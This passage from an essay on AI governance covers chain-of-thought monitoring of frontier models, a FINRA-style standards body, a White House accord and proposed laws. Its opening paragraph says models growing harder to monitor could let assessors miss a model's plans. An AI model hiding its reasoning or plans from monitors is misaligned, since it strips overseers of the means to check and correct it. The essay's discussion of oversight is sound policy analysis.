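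Assessors also need models whose reasoning people can read. Much of today's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Korbak and colleagues say that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and that companies should not adopt changes that make this worse. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* judges OpenAI's Astra to be substantially less monitorable than the earlier model Sol, though still monitorable. If models keep getting harder to monitor, assessors could have full access to the company and still miss a model's plans. Preventing this is up to the executives and directors who decide what kind of model to build next.

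#### A standards body

Each of OpenAI's four assessors negotiated its own terms with the company. A standards body could set the same terms for every company. Demis Hassabis's proposal for such a body is modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. The brokers pay for FINRA, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can reject its rules.

A body for AI would need the same kind of supervision, or the companies would be setting the standards they are judged by. It would also need a great deal of help from people inside the companies. Most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for a company that makes one, and a useful standard depends on companies admitting which of their tests failed to catch a problem. A company's representative must also have enough authority to accept a rule that will delay her own employer's model, because a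 chief executive could ignore even a very good standard written by a safety researcher.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI describes its embedded assessors as a way to meet the accord's commitments. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but dislikes that the company mentioned the accord and left out Altman's larger promise from earlier in September.

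AI safety auditors have few settled standards, unlike financial auditors, who compare a company's books with standards that accountants developed over many decades. Safety auditors would therefore have to rely on the company's records of who knew about a dangerous result, who approved the model anyway and what reasons they gave. Managers would need to write those things down even when the record made them look bad.

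The board committee reopens the dispute over seats, because it needs people who understand the auditor's reports and people who are willing to act on them. At Meta or xAI, the founder would control who sat on the committee. The accord would therefore help most at the companies that need it least, because their directors are already fairly independent.

#### Binding law

A law could make these checks compulsory, though proposals vary widely. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. Amodei's plan would instead let government agencies or licensed testers block particular models. If lawmakers could define superintelligence, a ban would leave directors with no decision to make about it. Under a licensing law, directors would still have plenty to decide, but they could no longer approve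 a model that had failed the government's tests.

Law binds every company under its jurisdiction at once, which no seat at a single company can do. Under such a law, a cautious director would not have to worry that a delay would give the lead to a less careful American rival. Companies in other countries could still catch up, which is why Christiano also wants international coordination.

Regulators would still depend on insiders. They need staff who understand frontier models and would have to recruit many of them from the companies and the safety community, as the US government did when it hired Christiano. They also need to know which questions to ask. Even California's attorney general, who can demand documents from OpenAI, complained about how little he received. An employee with legal protection who had seen the full record could have told him what was missing.
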